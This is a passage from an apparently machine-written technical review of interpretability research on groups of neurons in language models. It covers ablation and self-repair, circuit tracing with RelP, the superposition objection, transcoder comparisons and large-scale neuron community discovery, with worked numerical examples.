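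Replacing activations with very different values can also mislead tests of groups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others. These interactions grow with the distance between the old and new activations, and are negligible if the model is nearly linear between the two. An extreme ablation can therefore produce an apparent interaction that hardly matters within the neurons' normal range.

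### Later components that compensate

The backup heads that take over in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which later components respond to a removal so that the behaviour partly survives. McGrath and colleagues described it in Chinchilla 7B in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda attributed it partly to normalisation and partly to a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier attention head and do so less when that head is removed. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

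One way to measure a group's importance despite self-repair is to remove the group and hold the suspected backups at their original outputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this on its GPT-2 small task. Freezing the eight known backups reduced the margin between the right and wrong names by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight heads its own ranking picked reduced it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27, with a spread of 0.37 across runs. The backups seem to do the repair, and the method found them without their being identified in advance. Holding normalisation fixed separated the backups from other heads more clearly, so normalisation alone didn't produce the signal.

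Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that nothing switches on. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the true-or-false verdict, which they call the core. They then varied the core's dose and measured how much each of a set of later components contributed to the verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution followed a nearly straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

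Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and γ is how strongly it depends on the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay. In Llama-3-8B, for example, a neuron in layer 23 slightly opposes the verdict (−0.10) in the normal model but supports it (+0.25) when the core's signal is low enough. If this account is right, ablation only removes opposition that was already present in the normal model.

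Of the 81 components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. But the test covered only one task, with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The ratio of counterweights to relays is therefore weak evidence about neurons in general.

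The measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* are closer to Ahmad and colleagues' view, although the paper's description of its backups as dormant seems to conflict with it. The documented backups were already active in the intact model, where they added 0.57 to the right name's lead. This rose to 1.68 after the removal.

### Control groups and fresh prompts

Randomly chosen neurons are a weak control. Shilov and colleagues found that removing six of them leaves most predictions almost unchanged, so nearly any set of neurons active on a prompt would seem important by comparison. A fair control should match the group in size, layers and activity. For their large-scale comparison, they instead shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which preserves each group's size and layers and how often each neuron appears across groups. Shuffled groups still pass all three tests on some prompts,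 partly because the procedure tries many groups and sets of layers and counts any success. The comparison is fair because the shuffled groups get the same number of tries.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, it uses the 16 that best match the real set in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. With these sets removed, its ranking placed backups above other heads only 40% of the time, compared with about 94% for the real set. So the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads rather than to damage in general.

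Researchers also need to choose a group using one set of prompts and test it on another. If they pick the neurons that seemed most important on 100 prompts, some will have been picked by chance, and those will seem important again in a test on the same prompts. Arora and colleagues selected circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 others. Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts to find groups and another ten million to test them. Ahmad and colleagues chose their components from the weights alone and fixed the list before they varied any dose.

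If researchers keep only the fresh prompts on which a group has already passed the test, the results show how the group works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds. For their main case study, Shilov and colleagues therefore also sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group passed the test on them.

### Information that the model may not use

A group can also contain information without having much influence on the model's behaviour. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained a probe, a separate small classifier, to tell stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones using the outputs of attention heads. It was about 73% accurate on GPT-2 small and 80% on Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza then used Shapley values to rank the individual coordinates of those outputs by how much the probe relied on them. (The thesis calls these coordinates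 neurons, but they aren't MLP neurons.) Removing about 5% of the coordinates reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

Setting the top-ranked coordinates to zero changed the models' behaviour very little. The stereotype score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model prefers the stereotypical version, so 50 would mean no preference. The score fell from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama and from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2. D'Souza compares only the intact and ablated models, so it's hard to say whether zeroing random coordinates would have had the same effect.

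D'Souza suggests that many other components carry the same information, which is plausible because a probe on GPT-2's input embeddings alone reached 73%. Alternatively, the models may make little use of these coordinates when they choose a continuation. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the Shapley values measure how much the probe depends on each coordinate, not how much the model does. Freezing later components or removing much larger sets might separate them.

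### A test for cooperation between classes

The same tools could show whether two functional classes cooperate, such as a set of enrichment neurons in the middle layers (A) and a set of depletion neurons in later layers (B). Researchers would choose both sets using one group of prompts, then run new prompts four times: with both sets on, with only A off, with only B off, and with both off. They would calculate the interaction term from the four scores, preferably in logits, because using probabilities can create an apparent interaction where none exists.

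They would then repeat the runs with matched random sets in place of A, in place of B and in place of both. If A interacts with random late neurons as strongly as with B, the result is not evidence of a specific link between the classes. It would be better to intervene only on the members of each class that matter on the chosen prompts, and to change them by moderate amounts, because some classes contain so much of a layer that removing them entirely would break the model.

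A final set of runs would hold the direct path from A to B fixed. With A off, B's gate and linear readings would still include A's original write, while everything else in the model responded to its absence. An example with made-up scores shows what this adds:

| Condition | Normal paths | Direct path from A to B frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 4 | 4 |
| A off | 2 | 3 |
| B off | 3 | 3 |
| Both off | 2 | 2 |
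| Interaction | +1 | 0 |

With normal paths, B adds 2 − 2 = 0 when A is off and 4 − 3 = 1 when A is on. Freezing the direct path from A to B removes this interaction, so B's contribution depended on what it read directly from A. If the interaction had remained, it might have run through other components or normalisation, or arisen later in a neuron that reads both sets.

It isn't clear that anyone has run this full design on functional classes of neurons, though several experiments cover parts of it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing attention heads that retrieve earlier information with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. Backup heads contributed more after the full removal, but cutting only the direct input barely changed their contribution, so they seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the computation. Heads that suppress copied words, by contrast,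 contributed more when only the direct input was cut.

Ahmad and colleagues report the closest result for single neurons. In models with two core neurons, changing both at once affected later components more than changing either alone. At low doses, the effect was also larger than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers attribute the excess to the signal that one core neuron still carries when they hold only the other one fixed.

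## Tracing the neurons behind a chosen behaviour

Researchers need a proposed group of neurons before they can test it for necessity and sufficiency. Circuit tracing finds one by working backwards from a behaviour. Researchers choose a number that measures the behaviour and score how much every neuron contributes to that number. They keep the highest-scoring neurons, score the links between them, and test whether the resulting circuit still produces the behaviour. Arora and colleagues applied all of these steps to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

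### Scoring every neuron

The choice of measure limits which neurons the trace can find. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues use the logit difference between the two verbs, so the trace misses a neuron that raises both logits equally. For prompts without an obvious wrong answer, they add up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and keep every neuron that contributes at least 0.5% of the total.

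Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and a circuit counts the same neuron at two tokens as two members. Removing each one would take a separate run. Gradients take much less computation, because one backward pass gives the rate at which the measure m changes with each activation. But a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose m rises one for one with a neuron's activation v until v reaches 1, and then stays flat. At v = 3 the gradient is zero, even though removing the neuron would lower m by 1.

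Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a path instead. Take a prompt such as "The parents" and its partner "The parent", and call the neuron's activations on them v and v′. With n steps, the score is

IG = (v − v′) × (1/n) × Σ ∂m/∂v

where the sum runs over n evenly spaced points from just after v′ up to v. In the example, with v′ = 0 and ten steps, the gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the other seven. The score is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, close to the true effect of 1.

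In Arora and colleagues' formula, only one neuron's activation changes at a time. With enough steps, the neuron's score equals the change in m from replacing that activation with its partner's value. IG therefore misses redundant neurons, just as removing neurons one at a time does.

Arora and colleagues get better results with RelP, a method they developed at the same time as Jafari and colleagues. It needs a single backward pass, where their version of IG uses ten. RelP takes its gradients from a simplified copy of the model, which gives the same output on the prompt but treats three quantities as constants:

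- the divisor in each normalisation step
- the weight that each attention head gives to each token
- the factor s = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) in each neuron's gate, where g is the gate reading

The score is then

RelP = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken in the simplified model

Freezing s works because Swish(g) is g × s. Holding s at its value on the prompt replaces the Swish curve with a straight line that passes through the origin and the neuron's actual point on the curve.

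One product remains in the simplified model, because a gated neuron still multiplies its gate reading g by its linear reading l, giving an activation of s × g × l. The gradient calculation counts the whole activation once for the gate route and again for the linear route, which doubles the total credit, so RelP halves the gradient at each such product. Without this half rule, a path through ten MLP layers would receive 1,024 times the credit it should. The rule also makes the credit given to a neuron's inputs add up to the neuron's activation, provided the comparison is with zero and not with a partner prompt.

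The two neurons from the discussion of direct effects show how RelP divides credit. Neuron A's write raises neuron B's gate reading from 2 to 3 and its linear reading from 3 to 4, which brings B's activation to 11.43. At a gate reading of 3, s is 0.95, so A's share is

½ × 0.95 × (1 × 4 + 3 × 1) ≈ 3.33

B's other inputs get the remaining 8.10. Removing A would lower B's activation by 6.15, and removing all the other inputs would lower it by 10.70. These losses add up to far more than 11.43 because B needs both of its readings. A's Shapley value is 3.44, so RelP comes close to it in this case with much less computation. Neither score shows whether A adds to the other inputs or depends on them.

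Freezing these quantities also makes the method miss or underrate some neurons. A neuron that matters only because it changes which token an attention head attends to scores zero, since the attention weights are fixed. Entropy neurons should score far too low because they act largely through the final normalisation, which is also frozen. Arora and colleagues run their final tests on the original model, where these quantities can change, so leaving out neurons of either kind would lower a circuit's faithfulness.

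### Scoring the links

To score a link from A to B, Arora and colleagues apply the same calculation with B's activation in place of the output measure. Writing a and b for the two activations, and comparing with zero, they compute

RelP(A → B) = a × ∂b/∂a

flow(A → B) = RelP(A → B) / b × RelP(B)

The second line converts the link's strength into a share of the final output. In the example above, A supplies 3.33 / 11.43, or 29%, of B's activation. If B contributes 0.5 to the output measure, the flow from A through B is about 0.15.

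The gradient ∂b/∂a normally reflects A's total effect on B. To isolate the direct effect, Arora and colleagues treat the output of each MLP layer in between as a constant on the backward pass, so no gradient flows through it. Suppose A adds 0.3 to B directly and another 0.5 through neuron C. The link from A to B would normally score 0.8, including the 0.5 that the links from A to C and from C to B already account for. Stopping the gradient at C's layer reduces the score to 0.3. A direct link in this sense can still pass through attention heads, whose frozen weights let gradients through.

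### Subject-verb agreement

The benchmark has four tasks, each with a different sentence template. Some templates put a second noun between the subject and its verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model must choose "have" over "has". Arora and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each task and tested it on new prompts.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. Each coordinate is a sum of contributions from all the neurons in the layer, and the model doesn't apply a nonlinear function to it separately, as it does to produce each neuron's activation. With IG, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates at similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. With RelP, this gap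 closed, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

That is a very small part of the network, though the count leaves out the attention heads, which run normally throughout the test and can carry the subject's grammatical number from the noun to where the model predicts the verb. Arora and colleagues also traced a larger circuit of 500 neurons for the task with "near the cars", and its neurons follow a matching pattern. At the subject and the word after it, they are mostly in middle layers and respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, they are in very late layers and reflect the form of the verb.

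RelP may outperform other scoring methods only on small units. On a separate benchmark of circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random choices.

To select the links between neurons, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest links, along with any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing links. They reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 links when they stopped gradients at intermediate MLP layers, and did worse when they didn't.

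The paper calls these 100,000 links 10% of the candidates, but by its own count they are about 20%. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, and a link can only run forwards, so there are at most about 500,000 candidates, as the paper also states. The 10% figure would be right if the total counted each pair in both directions, but the paper doesn't explain it. The test also seems to replace the activations of dropped neurons without blocking individual links between the neurons that stay. If so, the result shows that link scores help to select neurons, but it is weaker evidence that any particular link matters.

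### The case against neurons as members

All of this assumes that neurons are the right parts to trace. The main objection is that a model probably represents far more concepts than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by representing each concept as a direction spread over many neurons, and these directions overlap.

Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way. For example, the concepts could be the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) in the space of the two activations. If only the first concept is present, the activations are 1 and 0. Projecting them onto the three directions gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero leaves only the first concept. If two concepts are present together, their readings drop to 0.5 each, so the scheme works best for concepts that rarely occur together. The first neuron takes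 part in all three concepts, so no single concept describes it.

If real models work like this, the members of a group should be directions, each involving many neurons, rather than individual neurons. Removing a group of neurons that carries one concept would also damage every other concept those neurons help to carry. The trace would miss a concept spread so thinly over a thousand neurons that none of them passed the cut-off. And a neuron's strongest examples would show only the concept that activates it most, which may be unrelated to its part in the traced behaviour.

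There is evidence of such mixing in real models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear cases of both superposition and neurons with a single meaning in language models. Liu, Miao and colleagues say in *NeuronScope* (2026) that neurons responding to several distinct concepts are widespread.

Researchers developed SAEs and transcoders to recover the underlying directions. An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, much like a neuron.

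### How far the agreement results answer it

Arora and colleagues reply that learned features have problems of their own. An SAE never reproduces the activations exactly, so a circuit of features leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. In their comparison, an SAE circuit could include this error term if it scored highly enough. SAEs also split one concept into several features, or have a specific feature that activates in place of a general one in some cases the general one should cover. Neurons are the parts the model computes with, so using them leaves no such error and requires no extra training.

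The agreement results also count against the form of the objection in which grammatical number is spread thinly over many thousands of neurons. A set of 200 neurons reproduces nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminates that preference.

These results are weaker evidence about whether each neuron has only one meaning, because most of a neuron's other meanings never come up in a fixed template. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and chemistry would seem to respond only to plurals in sentences about parents and secretaries. The distinction between singular and plural is also one of the most frequent in English, so a model is more likely to have neurons dedicated to it than to a rare name or phrase.

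The comparison also depends on the learned features. The main experiment used one set of SAEs, Llama Scope, with eight times as many features as the stream has dimensions. Better-trained SAEs might need fewer features. Arora and colleagues found similar patterns in two Gemma 2 models with different SAEs, where adding more features to the SAEs made little difference, so the result isn't specific to one set of SAEs. But they didn't test transcoders on this benchmark.

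### Transcoder features that turn out to be neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made that comparison directly in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They first split each gated neuron in two according to the sign of its activation. When the activation is strongly positive, the neuron responds mainly to the direction w_in + w_gate, and when it is strongly negative, to w_in − w_gate. In the earlier example of double-checking, the weights (0,1) and (1,0) sum to (1,1), the concept the neuron detects.

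They then looked for transcoder features whose reading and writing directions both match those of one such half-neuron, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined, these "neuron features" form a separate cluster. Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features and so make up about half of all feature activations in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, this share rises from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. The share in early layers is often close to zero.

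A second training run provides a further check, because a feature that reflects something in the model should appear again. In one experiment's smallest dictionary, about 7,600 of 8,100 neuron features had a close match in another run, compared with roughly 2,200 of the 24,000 or so other features. In a dictionary of a million features, over 90% of neuron features recurred, but only about 1% of the others did. That 1% still made up about half of all the recurring features, so some stable structure seems to exist beyond single neurons. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neuron features may be the only consistent structure of this kind that transcoders learn.

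Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B with a small number of the most active neurons at each token. Without any correction, these neurons reproduce the model's predictions poorly. With one trained linear correction to the layer's output, they matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although the transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what a transcoder learns improves reconstruction without affecting behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because they trained the correction partly on the predictions themselves. When they built attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders, Gemma Scope, outperformed the neurons.

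Neurons do worst on rare concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished the phrase from other text. For 75.6% of phrases, the text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase. For neurons the figure was close to zero, even though they scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 at distinguishing the phrases. A neuron can evidently help to identify a phrase without responding most strongly to it.

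At their highest activations, neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but across their full range they are clearly harder. A neuron feature is active only about a third as often as the neuron it matches, so it may capture only the neuron's clearest use. This suggests that studies of neuron groups should record the sign and range of each member's activation as well as its identity, because the same neuron could belong to one group when its activation is strongly positive and to another when it is weakly negative.

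### How many meanings a neuron has

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, accept that neurons mix meanings and try to separate them within each neuron. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text. It looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that affect a few vocabulary tokens very strongly and most others hardly at all. The measure of this sharpness is kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a few extreme values. If w is the weight vector and v a candidate direction, ROTATE minimises

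loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's effect on the vocabulary) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term favours directions with a sharp effect, the second keeps v near w, and λ sets the balance between them. After finding one direction, the method hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels.

A language model described each channel and wrote examples that fit the description. The channel passed if these examples activated the neuron more strongly than neutral ones. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% of SAE features matched to the same neurons and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. So one neuron can contain several separable meanings, and channels might be better units for building groups than whole neurons. But in three of the four layers, about half the channels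 or fewer passed clearly. Also, the SAEs were trained on the residual stream rather than to separate the meanings within a neuron.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire takes nearly the opposite view in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an October 2026 essay that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one central concept and that apparent mixtures are usually extensions of it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The addresses also contained "pr" words when decoded. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation.

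In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, where his 2023 project had interpreted 1.7% of neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

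These percentages depend on how loosely one defines a meaning. Thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look mixed. ROTATE might find many channels in a neuron that Cammarata would call one concept with offshoots. The difference would then be about where one meaning ends, and perhaps not about what the neuron does.

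Even if Cammarata is right, describing neurons one at a time doesn't explain what they do together. Hindustan Times illustrates Nanda's concern with an invented example in which a neuron for pointed objects contributes to a harmful plan only when combined with a neuron for socks. A researcher who had labelled both neurons accurately would still have no sign of the plan.

### Sparse models and combinations of neurons

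Researchers can also avoid the dispute by changing the model. In the 2025 paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained models to have sparse circuits. Most of the weights in these models are zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. Studying these models can show what a readable circuit looks like, but it can't settle how an ordinary, densely connected model represents its concepts.

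Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary architectures are changing in a similar way. Many recent models have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many separate MLPs and send each token through only a few of them. One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's results fits this idea. In the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron's strongest example contained the target phrase in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in the dense models.

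A compromise is to keep neurons as the parts and treat combinations of them as the units of meaning. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds each feature as a weighted sum of a few neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the model's output more effectively than SAE features did. Related features also shared some neuron combinations. If that holds generally, the superposition argument and the search for neuron groups overlap, because the few neurons that a concept is spread over form a small group.

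The evidence so far for treating individual neurons as the members of a group is strongest for frequent concepts and in late layers. For rare concepts and most early-layer processing, a trace that treats each neuron as a unit is more likely to miss the real parts or mix several of them together.

### Describing and grouping the traced neurons

To explain a behaviour using a list of 200 neurons, someone has to work out what those neurons do. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which provides one for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and Choi and colleagues kept the one that let a second model predict the neuron's activations most accurately.

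Such descriptions can miss a neuron's role in a circuit. In the sentences about secretaries and cars, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject has a label about the token "podem" for its positive activations and one about "direct references to objects or concepts" for its negative ones, but neither mentions grammatical number. Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves and found that the neuron responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, to what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese, including "podem". The labels come from the Instruct version of the model and the agreement circuits from the base version, which may explain part of the mismatch.

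Grouping these neurons is harder still. For a question about a state capital, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups by hand. The groups cover only 9% of the circuit, and the selection favours neurons that are easy to describe. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B, they similarly had a language model keep only neurons whose examples related to apology or distress.

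The four researchers who traced the agreement circuits later automated the process in *ADAG: Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs* (2026). Arora and colleagues write that their earlier work was limited by the lack of a principled way to cluster neurons and by the quality of its automatic descriptions. They say that ADAG, which runs from tracing to description without manual steps, largely overcomes both limits.

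Any automatic method for grouping neurons needs a measure of similarity. Grouping them by description carries over every mistake in the descriptions, so it would probably have separated the "podem" neuron from other neurons for number. Link scores can be used to group neurons without labels, because neurons that receive input from the same earlier neurons and send output to the same later ones probably have related functions. Link scores alone can't show whether such neurons are redundant, additive or synergistic.

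## Finding groups without choosing the behaviour first

Circuit tracing only finds groups for behaviours that a researcher has already thought to measure. Researchers can instead score how much each neuron matters across a large amount of ordinary text, group the neurons that repeatedly matter together, and then ask what each group does. Shilov and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, and call the resulting groups communities.

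### Linking neurons that matter on the same prompts

The method scores every neuron at the last token of each prompt. If h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the token the model ranks first, then

score = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

This estimates how much log p would change if the neuron were set to zero. It ignores the direction of the change, so a neuron that lowers the top token's probability can score as high as one that raises it. Shilov and colleagues keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons per prompt. They leave out the last two layers, where importance is spread over more neurons even on a single prompt.

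They scored ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical text. They added about half a million prompts chosen to include code, quiz questions and switches between languages.

The next step is to count how often each pair of neurons makes the top five on the same prompt. The raw count is misleading, because two neurons that are each important on many prompts will often coincide by chance. Shilov and colleagues therefore use a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what the two separate frequencies predict. They don't print their formula, but a standard version for N prompts is

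expected = n(A) × n(B) / N

z = (observed − expected) / √expected

Here n(A) is the number of prompts on which neuron A ranks in the top five, and √expected approximates how much the count would vary by chance.

Suppose A makes the top five on 20,000 of the ten million prompts and B on 10,000. If they were unrelated, they would coincide on about 20 prompts, give or take 4.5. If they coincide on 60, z is 40 / 4.5 ≈ 8.9, which passes the threshold of 8 for a link. Two neurons that make the top five on 200,000 and 30,000 prompts would coincide on about 600 by chance. If they coincide on 660, z is only 2.4, so they get no link, even though they coincide eleven times as often as A and B.

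Shilov and colleagues also require at least five coincidences before linking two neurons. Without this rule, rare neurons would be linked by accident. If two neurons are each in the top five on 100 prompts, the number of coincidences expected by chance is 0.001, so a single coincidence gives a z-score of about 32.

A link between two neurons means they tend to be important for the same predictions. It doesn't show that either affects the other, or that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

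### From links to communities

To divide the network of links into groups, Shilov and colleagues use the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding densely connected parts of a network. It looks for the division that maximises a quality score. With the version they chose, the Constant Potts Model, each community contributes

(sum of the links inside it) − γ × (number of pairs inside it)

where each link counts by its z-score. The resolution γ is therefore a price for every pair of neurons that share a community, whether or not they have a link.

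Suppose neurons A and B have a link of 300, and C has a link of 100 to each. With γ at 64, all three together score 500 − 3 × 64 = 308, while A and B alone score 300 − 64 = 236, so C stays in the group. With γ at 256, all three score −268 and A and B alone score 44, so C drops out. A link of 300 isn't extreme with this much text. By the formula above, two neurons that are each important on 20,000 prompts reach it if they are important together on about 1,900.

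No single resolution suits every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six values of the resolution parameter γ, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. They removed the 17 "always on" neurons and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

### How many predictions the communities explain

They then ran the tests for necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity on new prompts. A prompt counts as explained if one community passes all three tests in at least one layer. The communities explain 10.3% of prompts, or 8.7% if a single community must pass in at least four layers together, and 3.3% if it must pass in at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons alone explain 6.7% of prompts.

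The standard for "explained" is lenient, because a community only has to stand in for the MLP neurons of the tested layers. However, the 10.3% is a share of all prompts, including any on which no group could have passed because removing those layers barely changes the prediction.

The random baseline of about 3% comes from a smaller experiment that used one million prompts to find communities. The 10,000 most useful real communities explained 9.94% of test prompts, while shuffled ones explained 2.91%. Only communities that had explained at least one prompt were shuffled, so even the shuffled groups consist of influential neurons. Some of their successes probably come from prompts where one neuron accounts for most of a layer's effect, because any group containing that neuron would explain the prompt.

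The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons:

| Score used to pick the top five | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Groups of neurons that are strongly active together did no better than shuffled groups of important neurons. So, at least by these tests, being active at the same time is a poor sign that neurons jointly produce a prediction.

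Coverage rose only from 9.94% to 10.3% with ten times as much text. The two figures come from different test sets, and the first counts only 10,000 communities, but they suggest that adding more text of the same kind would still leave most of the remaining prompts unexplained.

### What the communities do

A language model, gpt-5.6-terra, labelled the 5,281 communities that were found at a resolution of 256 and explained at least ten new prompts. For each community, it read up to 100 of these prompts, along with the studied model's predictions before and after the community was removed. The last column of the table gives each type's share of the prompts that these communities explain.

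| Type of behaviour | Example | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | raises "each" where "each other" fits | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | lowers "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | closes a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Sub-word completion | finishes a word that starts with "arch" | 8.0% | 6.0% |
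| Topic | raises words about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | multiplies two numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Other | varied or unclear effects | 5.3% | 2.5% |

On average, a grammar group explains about 16 times as many prompts as a topic group. Almost any text involves choices such as "is" or "are", but far fewer texts use football vocabulary.

The types also differ in depth. Token suppression is concentrated in the last of the 30 layers, grammar mostly from layer 18 onwards, and retrieval and computation around layers 17 to 22. Sub-word completion peaks in the first layer. Many communities have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers, but some span about 15 layers. The community that determines whether the model writes "is" or "are", for example, has nine neurons in nine layers. Without it, the model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with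 "is".

Shilov and colleagues treat the labels as illustrative, since they may be inaccurate or too broad. The labels are also based only on prompts where the community had passed the tests. The labelling model's instructions included expected rates for two of the finer labels, based on an earlier review by hand, which may have biased the totals towards those rates.

### A check against known arithmetic neurons

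Other work had already identified some groups, so the scoring step can be checked against them. Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that take part in addition, including in questions about hours, months and weekdays. They searched for directions that carry the calculation, then picked neurons that write along those directions. Shilov and colleagues scored 256 prompts of each kind and listed the 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average score.

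| Prompts | Known neurons recovered |
|---|---|
| Numerical addition | 17 of 28 |
| Hours | 20 of 26 |
| Months | 13 of 16 |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 |

The layer has 14,336 neurons, so a random list of 40 would contain far less than one of the 28 on average. The score clearly finds relevant neurons, but it missed 11 of the 28 on addition itself.

The check provides less evidence about the communities. It ranks neurons by their average over prompts that are all of one kind, while the full method keeps only the top five neurons on each prompt and has to find which prompts belong together. The addition community that Shilov and colleagues highlight has eight neurons spread over layers 18 and 19, so it can contain at most seven of the 28.

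### What the method misses

The method scores and removes neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", that token is the equals sign, so the group that produces the answer can't include neurons that process the 2 or the 5 at those earlier tokens.

At any one resolution, each neuron belongs to just one community. If a neuron for plural nouns helps with both verb agreement and word endings, the algorithm must either put it in the community for one of those tasks or merge the two communities. Pooling six resolutions partly relieves this restriction, because the neuron can belong to different communities at different values of γ.

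The communities also depend on the text and on the resolution, which is set by γ. The best single value of γ explains only 5.7% of prompts, while all six values together explain 10.3%. A behaviour with no community may therefore still rely on a small group of neurons. The behaviour may have been too rare in the text, the scores may have missed the group, or the clustering may have split it up.

### Coalitions within a layer

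Members of a community matter on the same prompts. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026) instead tried to build groups directly from synergy. They borrowed the hedonic game from economics. In such a game, players form groups, and each player cares only about who else is in its group. Here, a neuron's "preference" is just a ranking of possible groups, calculated from scores for pairs of neurons.

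The experiments used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B fine-tuned to output a single number for a search query and a document. The main task was reranking, where the number measures how relevant the document is to the query. The other tasks were simpler, such as estimating what fraction of the query's words occur in the document. The fine-tuning changed only the MLP weights in layers 7 to 14, so the coalitions concern what these layers learned for the task, not how a model predicts text.

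The method needs an affinity for every pair of neurons in a layer, and the paper tries two definitions. The first uses output weights and activations:

affinity(A, B) = (1 − |cos(w_out(A), w_out(B))|) × correlation(a, b)

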